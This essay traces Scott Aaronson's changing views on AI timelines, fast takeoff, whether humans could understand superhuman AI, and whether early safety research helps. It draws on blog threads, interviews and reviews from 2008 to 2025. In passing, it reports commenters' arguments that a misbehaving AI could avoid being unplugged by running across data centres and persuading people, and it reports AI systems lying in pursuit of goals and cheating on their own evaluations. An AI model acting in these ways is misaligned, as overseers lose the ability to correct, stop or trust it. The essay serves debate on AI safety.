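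The history of language models mostly supports Aaronson's view. OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2 had only six authors, but they built on a network design that Google researchers had published two years earlier. OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4, in 2023, had nearly 300 names, and the computing power alone cost more than any small group could afford. People who still defend the small-team view say that a few researchers with exclusive use of much better AI tools could outpace a large laboratory. That may yet happen, but a large laboratory would probably have built the tools.

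### The other half of the conversation

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of reality. Yudkowsky thought this interpretation was obviously correct. Aaronson accepted that decoherence, a process in which a system becomes entangled with its surroundings, explains why nobody sees large objects in two states at once. He was unsure whether decoherence was enough to connect the theory with what people experience, or whether something more was needed.

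In the comments, Aaronson said the question mattered even though the interpretations agree about every experiment anyone can do in the foreseeable future. One reason was that they suggest different ideas. Many-worlds led to quantum computing, and a rival, Bohmian mechanics, led to Bell's inequality, which tests whether purely local causes can explain nature. The interpretations might also predict different results if someone could put their own brain into a superposition of two states. Aaronson took many-worlds seriously but did not grant that it was obvious, and he treated the Singularity the same way.

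Not all of Yudkowsky's own readers on LessWrong sided with him. Several could not see why many-worlds should be the default view. One reader thought Yudkowsky understood quantum mechanics better than Aaronson did, but found one of Yudkowsky's remarks very misleading because it implied that many-worlds would remove the difficulty of uniting quantum mechanics with gravity.

LessWrong readers were a little disappointed. One wrote that Yudkowsky had repeated familiar arguments while Aaronson "fought a rearguard action without saying anything game-changing". Another put this down to Aaronson's liking for points of agreement, and Aaronson apologised on his blog in case the two had agreed too much. One reader there admired his "Obama-like conduct". A later LessWrong commenter said he had discovered the site and SIAI by watching the conversation. In 2013 MIRI announced in *New Transcript* that three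 volunteers had typed it out, after the institute cited it in an essay on when AI would arrive.

### Uncertainty in the exponent

In December 2023 some rationalists circulated the old conversation on Twitter to ridicule Aaronson, who by then was working on AI safety at OpenAI. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson called his 2009 performance "piss-poor" and said that he had known it at the time. He recalled saying that his "uncertainty was in the exponent", meaning that he did not know whether the wait would be tens, hundreds, or thousands of years.

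He attached no probabilities to this, so the following ones are invented purely for illustration. Suppose that the wait is somewhere between 10 and 10,000 years, and spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold step is equally likely. There are three such steps: 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 to 10,000. The chance that AI arrives within t years is then

P(t) = log₁₀(t / 10) / 3

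This gives AI about a 16% chance of arriving within 30 years and exactly a one-in-three chance within 100. Half the probability lies beyond 316 years, and the average wait is about 1,450 years. Someone with these beliefs could truthfully say that AI might well take thousands of years, but would also have to accept a one-in-three chance that it arrives within Yudkowsky's range of one to ten decades. Nobody would ignore that chance of something that could end civilisation merely because the average wait was long. There might be nothing useful to do about it, but that is a separate argument.

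The chance of AI within a century depends heavily on where the range begins, and it is zero if the range begins at 100 years. Aaronson's guess in 2008, "many more centuries or millennia", seems closer to that range. But he needed a reason to exclude the first hundred years, and "we don't even know how hard it is" does not provide one.

A reader called Shmi, replying to the 2023 post, said the uncertainty had been "Knightian", the economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can sensibly express as odds, which would be a reason to give no probabilities at all. Aaronson had said much the same in 2008 when he listed the extraterrestrials and the plagues. But a person who declines to give odds still has to decide what to do, and anyone who plans as though AI were far off has in practice treated the early dates as impossible.

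Aaronson came to nearly the same conclusion. He had thought he was being radically uncertain when he pointed out that no trend could reliably predict when human-level AI would come, and he still thought this was right in a sense. His mistake was to put the burden of proof on people who predicted dramatic change but not on people who predicted that things would stay much the same. He compared this to how most of the world treated COVID in early 2020. Earlier in 2023 he had told AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, that he had never dismissed the rationalists' worldview or wholeheartedly endorsed it. That accurately describes what he had said. But he lived for a decade as if he had dismissed it, because he put the burden of proof only on those who predicted dramatic change.

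### His defence of his younger self

In his own defence, Aaronson also wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to have expected someone to discover a revolutionary "key" to AI, which nobody did. Progress came instead from training bigger neural networks with more data and computing power, which worked better than either man had expected.

This defence describes Yudkowsky fairly well. His 2008 comment had said that Moore's law would not work for "doodlysquat" on AI, but cheaper computing turned out to be a large part of the story. The defence leaves out Aaronson's own alternative, which was that researchers would have to open a million little doors one by one. Instead, they used much the same kind of network, trained in much the same way, for translation, programming and mathematics, and put a great deal of engineering into making it larger and faster. Aaronson was right to doubt that there was a single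 key, but his long timescale assumed a million keys, and that assumption held up no better. Yudkowsky's main point against him in 2008, that nobody could tell how far off AI was, did not depend on there being a single key.

Aaronson added that most AI experts, like nearly everyone else, had not foreseen what neural networks would do from about 2012 onwards. In a reply under his post, Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that around 2010 he and his colleagues thought they understood learning reasonably well, and that their theory suggested such progress was impossible with any method in sight. He added that new methods could as easily have taken 100 or even 1,000 years. This is good evidence that Aaronson was no more foolish than the specialists. It also fits the argument Yudkowsky had made about flight and atomic energy, that experts' sense of how far off an advance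 is has very little predictive value and so cannot support a long forecast.

Aaronson acknowledged that Kurzweil was one of the few who did foresee it, but he had discounted Kurzweil because dates like 2045 were too precise to come from any sound method. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, described a similar unresolved conflict in the comments. He found some of Kurzweil's predictions wildly optimistic and poorly argued, yet Kurzweil's record was better than his own, and over time he had come to lean towards Kurzweil's side. It was reasonable to doubt the 2045 date in 2008, but that doubt was not evidence for any later date.

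Even in hindsight, Aaronson knew of no principle from which he should have predicted the boom, because researchers still could not say in advance which abilities would appear at which scale. This is his strongest defence, and it answers the charge that he should have named the year. But he could have given more weight to early dates without such a principle, and he had more to go on than most people. He had made remarks about processing power and the web in 2012, and he recalled being struck in 2014 by the thought that one could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't already trying it, and assumed they had a good reason he didn't know about.

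## Did he think an AI could outrun human understanding, and that safety research could help?

By 2012 Aaronson had said a good deal about when human-level AI might arrive but very little about what would happen next. On 26 May that year, a reader called Alexander Kruel commented on his post about killer robots. Kruel was wondering whether to give money to SIAI and wanted an outside expert's opinion of the intelligence explosion. He asked how likely it was that an AI with roughly the competence of a human professional would turn itself into something vastly superhuman within hours, days or a few years. He also asked whether complexity theory suggested that extra computing power would bring smaller and smaller gains in intelligence.

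### No barrier in mathematics or physics

Aaronson answered that no theorem of computer science would stop an AI from improving itself. Researchers have known since Gödel, Turing and von Neumann that simple programs can rewrite their own code, copy themselves, simulate much more complicated programs and generate new ones. He found the idea of a mathematical barrier to a machine "making itself smarter" unintelligible. He didn't think P versus NP supplied one either. Most theorists expect that P does not equal NP, which would put many problems beyond any fast program. But he told John Horgan in 2016, in Scientific American's *Scott Aaronson Answers Every Ridiculously Big Question I Throw at Him*, that robots planning an uprising wouldn't need to solve all those problems, only to be smarter than people.

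Aaronson knew of no fundamental reason why an AI couldn't keep upgrading its hardware long after it had surpassed humans, and the physical limits he knew of were enormous. Arguments from black-hole physics suggest that a square metre of surface can hold at most about 10⁶⁹ qubits, the quantum version of bits. Dark energy, which speeds up the expansion of the universe, limits the region an AI could ever use to a radius of about 10⁶¹ Planck lengths, the tiny scale at which current physics stops working. According to the holographic principle, the information a region can hold grows with its surface area, so squaring the radius gives a ceiling of roughly 10¹²² qubits. Aaronson added that reaching the ceiling might take more energy than the observable universe could supply, and that physicists have little direct evidence about such extremes.

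Kruel replied that he had never doubted the possibility, since evolution had already produced intelligence from simple beginnings. He was asking about speed, because people could adapt to a machine that improved slowly, or stop it. Aaronson apologised for misunderstanding. He had only the personal opinions he had given in 2008 on how fast an AI might take over and how worried to be, and he doubted that anyone could speak on such questions with academic expertise. He offered no worked-out argument against a fast takeoff, and his 2008 reasons didn't contain one either, because AI research could take centuries to reach human level and then go far past it in a week.

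In the same thread, he did tell a story relevant to Kruel's question about diminishing gains. Virginia Vassilevska Williams had recently found a way to multiply two n-by-n matrices in about n^2.373 steps. She had used a computer search that was limited partly by the time it takes to multiply matrices. Faster multiplication would therefore help people find even faster methods, and at her MIT talk Aaronson asked whether a "Matrix Multiplication Singularity" was approaching. He was joking, but it is a good example of a feedback loop that cannot run away. The exponent can never fall below 2, because just writing down the answer takes n² steps, and each gain may be harder to find than the last. Aaronson's answer to Kruel doesn't help us judge whether self-improving AI would be like this or like Yudkowsky's chain reaction.

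### Understanding a machine in slow motion

Aaronson thought there was a limit to how far an AI could outrun human understanding. The only notion he had "real trouble with" in *The Singularity Is Far* was that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. He compared it with the natural mistake of expecting some machine to be as far above a Turing machine as a Turing machine is above a finite automaton. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states, cannot even check whether an arbitrarily long string of brackets is balanced. A Turing machine, which adds an unlimited tape for notes, can do that and vastly more. The Church-Turing thesis rules out another such jump, and past a certain threshold machines differ only in speed. If humans are past the threshold too, they could understand history after the Singularity by playing it in extreme slow motion.

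In his answer to Kruel, Aaronson turned this into a conjecture. For every AI that can exist in the physical world there is some number k such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well if it ran k times slower. He added that k might be something like 10²⁰. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the time needed to follow one second of such a machine's thought would be

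10²⁰ seconds ÷ (3.2 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 3 × 10¹² years

That is 3 trillion years, more than 200 times the age of the universe. In an 80-year life, a person would get through about 25 trillionths of a second.

A reader called Jon objected that people already differ in kind, because someone with an IQ of 85 could match Einstein's work only by going through every possible string of symbols and recognising the right one. Aaronson replied that he wasn't relying on that sort of search. He argued that any careful person, say one who could get a B- in his undergraduate course, can learn to trace a program's execution with pencil and paper. By the Church-Turing thesis, the AI is equivalent to some program, so this person could trace its every step and eventually work out what it was doing and why. This would be absurdly slow, but not exponentially slower than the AI.

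The difficulty is with the words "and why". Lou Scheffer pointed out that plenty of people could follow a standard matrix routine line by line, but far fewer understand why it works or could guess what changing a line would do. He also mentioned high-temperature superconductors, which physicists think obey ordinary quantum mechanics. A person could in principle simulate that step by step, yet thousands of very able people had worked on these materials for decades without understanding them. Another commenter, asdf, thought that time was the wrong resource to worry about. An immortality pill would give the reader unlimited time, but a brain has a fixed size, so the reader would need a second pill to enlarge it and would then be superhuman. Pencil and paper make up for the shortage of memory, but someone in the thread fairly asked whether the person then understands, or only the person and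 the paper together.

When the conjecture came up on LessWrong in 2013, a commenter illustrated this worry with a dog. Suppose the dog is immortal, very fast and so well trained that it can simulate Mathematica, a program that does calculus. By Aaronson's reasoning, the dog seems able to understand integral calculus. The commenter wasn't sure Aaronson meant anything so strong, but it's hard to see which step of his argument excludes the dog. Aaronson had answered a similar objection about mice in 2008 by saying that perhaps only humans can take in an arbitrary program. If so, understanding depends on something about human minds besides the ability to carry out steps, and the Church-Turing thesis is no evidence that this other factor has an upper limit.

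Aaronson also cited David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, whose argument is about understanding from the start. In a passage that the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022) quotes on his blog, Deutsch holds that humans are already "universal explainers", so no mind can be superhuman, and automation can only give human thinking more speed and working memory. This answers the dog example, since dogs don't explain anything. But it assumes that people can eventually grasp any explanation, which Scheffer and asdf doubted.

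Even if the conjecture is true, it provides very little safety. With k at 100, a supervisor would need just over three months to check one day of the machine's thinking, which might be worth doing before a big decision. With k at 10²⁰, the machine would have acted before the supervisor had read anything, and its owners could prevent that only by slowing it down almost completely. Today's developers can record every arithmetical step a neural network takes, which is all that Aaronson's argument requires, and they still often can't say why it gave the answer it did. One of the 2012 commenters expected this, writing that he could simulate a neural network by hand and make no sense of it. Aaronson may not have held the conjecture very firmly. In 2016 he told Scientific American that people might eventually have to worry about an AI "that is to us as we are to garden slugs". That comparison seems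 to conflict with the conjecture, because a slug couldn't trace a program at any speed.

### Would early work have helped?

Aaronson wasn't sure in 2008 that people could prepare for the Singularity, although it would seem sensible to work out beforehand how to make a powerful AI safe if it might be impossible to supervise once it was running. A reader called Jay had suggested that people should assume the Singularity was close, so as to be on the alert, and then wondered whether preparing for it was even possible. Aaronson agreed that this was exactly the question, and said that if the Singularity was many centuries off, nobody could know how to prepare, or whether preparing would do more harm than good.

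Vladimir Nesov, who gave the fullest reply, argued that nobody could be sure AI was centuries away, and that it differed from other hard problems because there might be no second attempt. He said that whoever built the first powerful AI would set the course of everything afterwards, and that people could correct a mistake only if the machine had been built to let them. Aaronson said he understood the argument but doubted that thinking about it "at such an early stage" would help. Nesov answered that they didn't know it was an early stage. The field might find what it needed within five years, and it didn't yet have even a community of researchers who understood the problem.

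Nesov made a good case for urgency but said little about what anyone should do in practice. Mitchell Porter, another commenter, was more specific. He said that Yudkowsky had gone some way towards reducing his goal to a few exactly stated problems. If people and machines simply maximised utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome, then making AI friendly would mean ensuring that the first superhuman machine's function stood in the right relation to everybody else's. Porter admitted that human minds don't divide up so neatly. Still, Aaronson didn't reply, though this was the kind of easier question he recommended looking for.

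By 2012 he had found an ally in Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had just published a long critique of SIAI. Karnofsky distinguished AI "tools", which give advice, from "agents", which act on their own. Aaronson wasn't sure how far he agreed with that distinction, but he called the piece one of the wisest things he had read on the subject. He thought its broader point was the same as his own: the uncertainties were so staggering that nobody could say with confidence whether research on friendly AI would raise the chance of catastrophe, lower it or make no difference. So he advised Kruel to donate only if he wanted to support what SIAI was tangibly doing at the time, chiefly its Singularity Summit conference and Yudkowsky's blog posts on rationality.

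A commenter in the same thread suggested that work on safety could make things worse. Human values are complex, he said, and complex systems fail in ways nobody foresees, so a nearly friendly AI might keep people alive in a living hell, whereas an indifferent one would merely kill them. He was content for SIAI to exist, but said he would try to get its funding cut if he thought it had even a small chance of building what it planned.

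Aaronson repeated the doubt in his 2013 essay on free will, right after calling believers in the Singularity scientific conservatives. He asked how they could be confident that their precautions wouldn't backfire, given how little anyone knew about AI. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI and had written its essay on when AI would arrive, thought this objection was separate from the one about dates. He asked Aaronson about it and reported the answer on LessWrong with his permission. Aaronson said that his objection about precautions simply followed from the one about dates. Muehlhauser then asked whether he would think the same if he shared MIRI's estimates. Aaronson replied that if he gave any significant weight to AI within a few decades, his views about the most pressing tasks would "almost certainly be different".

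That answer makes the timing of AI matter much more than it seemed to. For five years he had said that he didn't know when AI would come and that nobody knew how to prepare, as though these were two separate reasons to leave the subject alone. But the second was a good reason only if AI was almost certainly far off, and, as the logarithmic example showed, someone as uncertain as he claimed to be should have seen a significant chance of AI arriving in the next few decades. Muehlhauser said that if he had thought AI was centuries away, he would have mostly agreed with Aaronson.

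Others on LessWrong attacked the doubt itself. One thought the risk of backfiring was overstated for most research, and asked whether Aaronson believed that work on P versus NP was as likely to reduce our understanding of it as to increase it. That is a fair point about understanding, but Aaronson was worried about consequences, and better understanding can have bad consequences. A second reader suggested that advances in AI might help a careless builder as much as a careful one. Someone objected that Aaronson had been talking about steps taken specifically to make AI friendly, not AI research in general.

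A participant who was studying past forecasts for MIRI gave a more modest example of failure. Attempts to improve on a simple statistical law for the frequency of earthquakes had repeatedly produced worse predictions. Aaronson still expected MIRI's research to do more good than harm, though he thought other causes were a better use of money. His main worry was that the work would be irrelevant. He thought a safety researcher who didn't know what kind of AI people would build was like a child psychologist who had never met a child. Irrelevance was the more serious danger, because MIRI was then studying how a machine that reasons by formal proof could trust its successors, and the powerful systems that arrived a decade later were neural networks that nobody had designed to reason that way.

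### Changing his mind, 2016 to 2025

Horgan asked Aaronson in 2016 whether he believed in the Singularity. Aaronson said it was possible, but probably not among the top ten things that kept him awake at night. He thought that if civilisation was to last long enough for unfriendly AI to become the main concern, it would probably have to deal first with global warming, water shortages and "nuclear-armed theocrats". Working directly on AI safety might therefore be like working directly on P versus NP when there were easier problems to solve first. But P versus NP has no deadline, whereas if AI arrives before the easier problems are solved, it will be too late to turn to AI safety.

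He also explained to Scientific American why he preferred the ethical problems of existing AI, such as how a neural network could justify turning down a loan. With those problems, people can try things, make mistakes and improve, which is arguably the only way they have ever mastered anything. With the Singularity they would get one chance, and he thought humans had no idea how to get such things right. Nesov had argued that having only one chance was a reason to start early. Aaronson granted that there would be no choice but to try if the deadline were ten years away. But his friends' estimates had always struck him as "on the aggressive side", though he had no better ones. He now also said that his own research might backfire, either because it revealed how to build AI before people were ready or because it made everyone feel safer than they were.

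Eighteen months later, in a December 2017 post called *Quickies*, Aaronson was less sure. He was "profoundly annoyed" by an essay in which the AI researcher François Chollet argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Chollet cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which in Aaronson's summary means that no method beats brute-force search on random problems. Aaronson thought this was trivial and no use for understanding the limits of AI, because the problems people care about aren't random, which is why brains are useful. Chollet also argued that most intelligence lies in culture, that the cleverest people don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary things, and that humans don't recursively improve themselves. Aaronson answered the second claim by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. He found some valuable criticisms in the essay, but nothing near the standard of proof that computer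 scientists expect for an impossibility. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as Kurzweil's.

He then said his views on AI risk had "evolved" with the success of deep learning. By 2017 a program had beaten all humans at Go without studying any human games, and many of the AI researchers he trusted most had begun to think they should worry. He still ranked authoritarianism, climate change and nuclear war higher, but no longer by much. He said he was mildly in favour of superintelligence coming sooner, because he would rather take his chances with it than with a "delusional autocrat". When a reader worried about leaving the matter to Google, Aaronson said he would choose its engineers over the American political system every time. The reader replied that a company built to maximise profit would build an AI that did the same.

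Under the same post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin asked why people couldn't just unplug a machine that misbehaved. A commenter called mnov replied that large systems run in many data centres at once, on platforms designed to keep working if any one centre is lost, and that a clever machine could persuade people not to switch it off. Unplugging might still work, but these two points make it a poor substitute for preparation.

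In October 2019 Aaronson's *Book Review* discussed *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the journalist Tom Chivers's book about the rationalists. Progress in deep learning had persuaded him that human-level AI within his lifetime was a "live possibility". AI-risk researchers had also started to publish papers that interested him, some on problems he could imagine working on if quantum computing ever got boring. His former student Paul Christiano had already switched to AI safety. Aaronson's second objection had therefore changed as well as his first, because someone like him now had something to work on. But he still didn't know whether misaligned AI was a risk worth worrying about in his lifetime, his children's or even the next 500 years. By the standard he had given Muehlhauser, a live possibility within his lifetime should have determined his priorities, but it didn't until 2022, when he took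 leave to work on safety at OpenAI.

In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares sent Aaronson a draft of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a review of the same name, Aaronson recalled that around 2008 he, like most of his computer science colleagues, had thought Yudkowsky's worries "comically premature", even if possible in theory. He now wished he had changed his mind before events forced him to. AI systems had already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and cheated on their own evaluations, as Yudkowsky had warned, and Aaronson wanted governments to be much more cautious. He remained less confident of doom than Yudkowsky and Soares. When he reached the part where an AI releases nanotechnology that eats the surface of the earth in hours or days, much of him still felt that there must be practical bottlenecks. This intuition was the closest he had come to answering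 Kruel's question about speed.

Aaronson did not take back his other objection. A commenter called matt argued that the people who worried in 2015 had achieved nothing significant with their ten-year head start, because useful safety work requires an actual AI to study. Aaronson agreed that "what exactly do you want me to do about it?" had been a good question in 2008. He added that Yudkowsky may even have hastened what he feared, since the attention he drew to AI played a direct role in the founding of DeepMind and then OpenAI. If so, the backfire Aaronson had warned about happened, but through publicity more than research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, disagreed with matt. He quoted a complaint that people who had said safety work could wait for a real AI now had one, and that its makers were relying on "the dumbest possible short-term strategy".

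Matt's claim is too strong. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI on human judgments of its behaviour, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. This safety research was done years before the systems it was meant for existed, and it mattered. It also made those systems much easier to sell, so it is hard to say whether it made the world safer. For 2025, at least, Aaronson thought his old question had a straightforward answer, which was more regulation for safety and transparency and more research on alignment.
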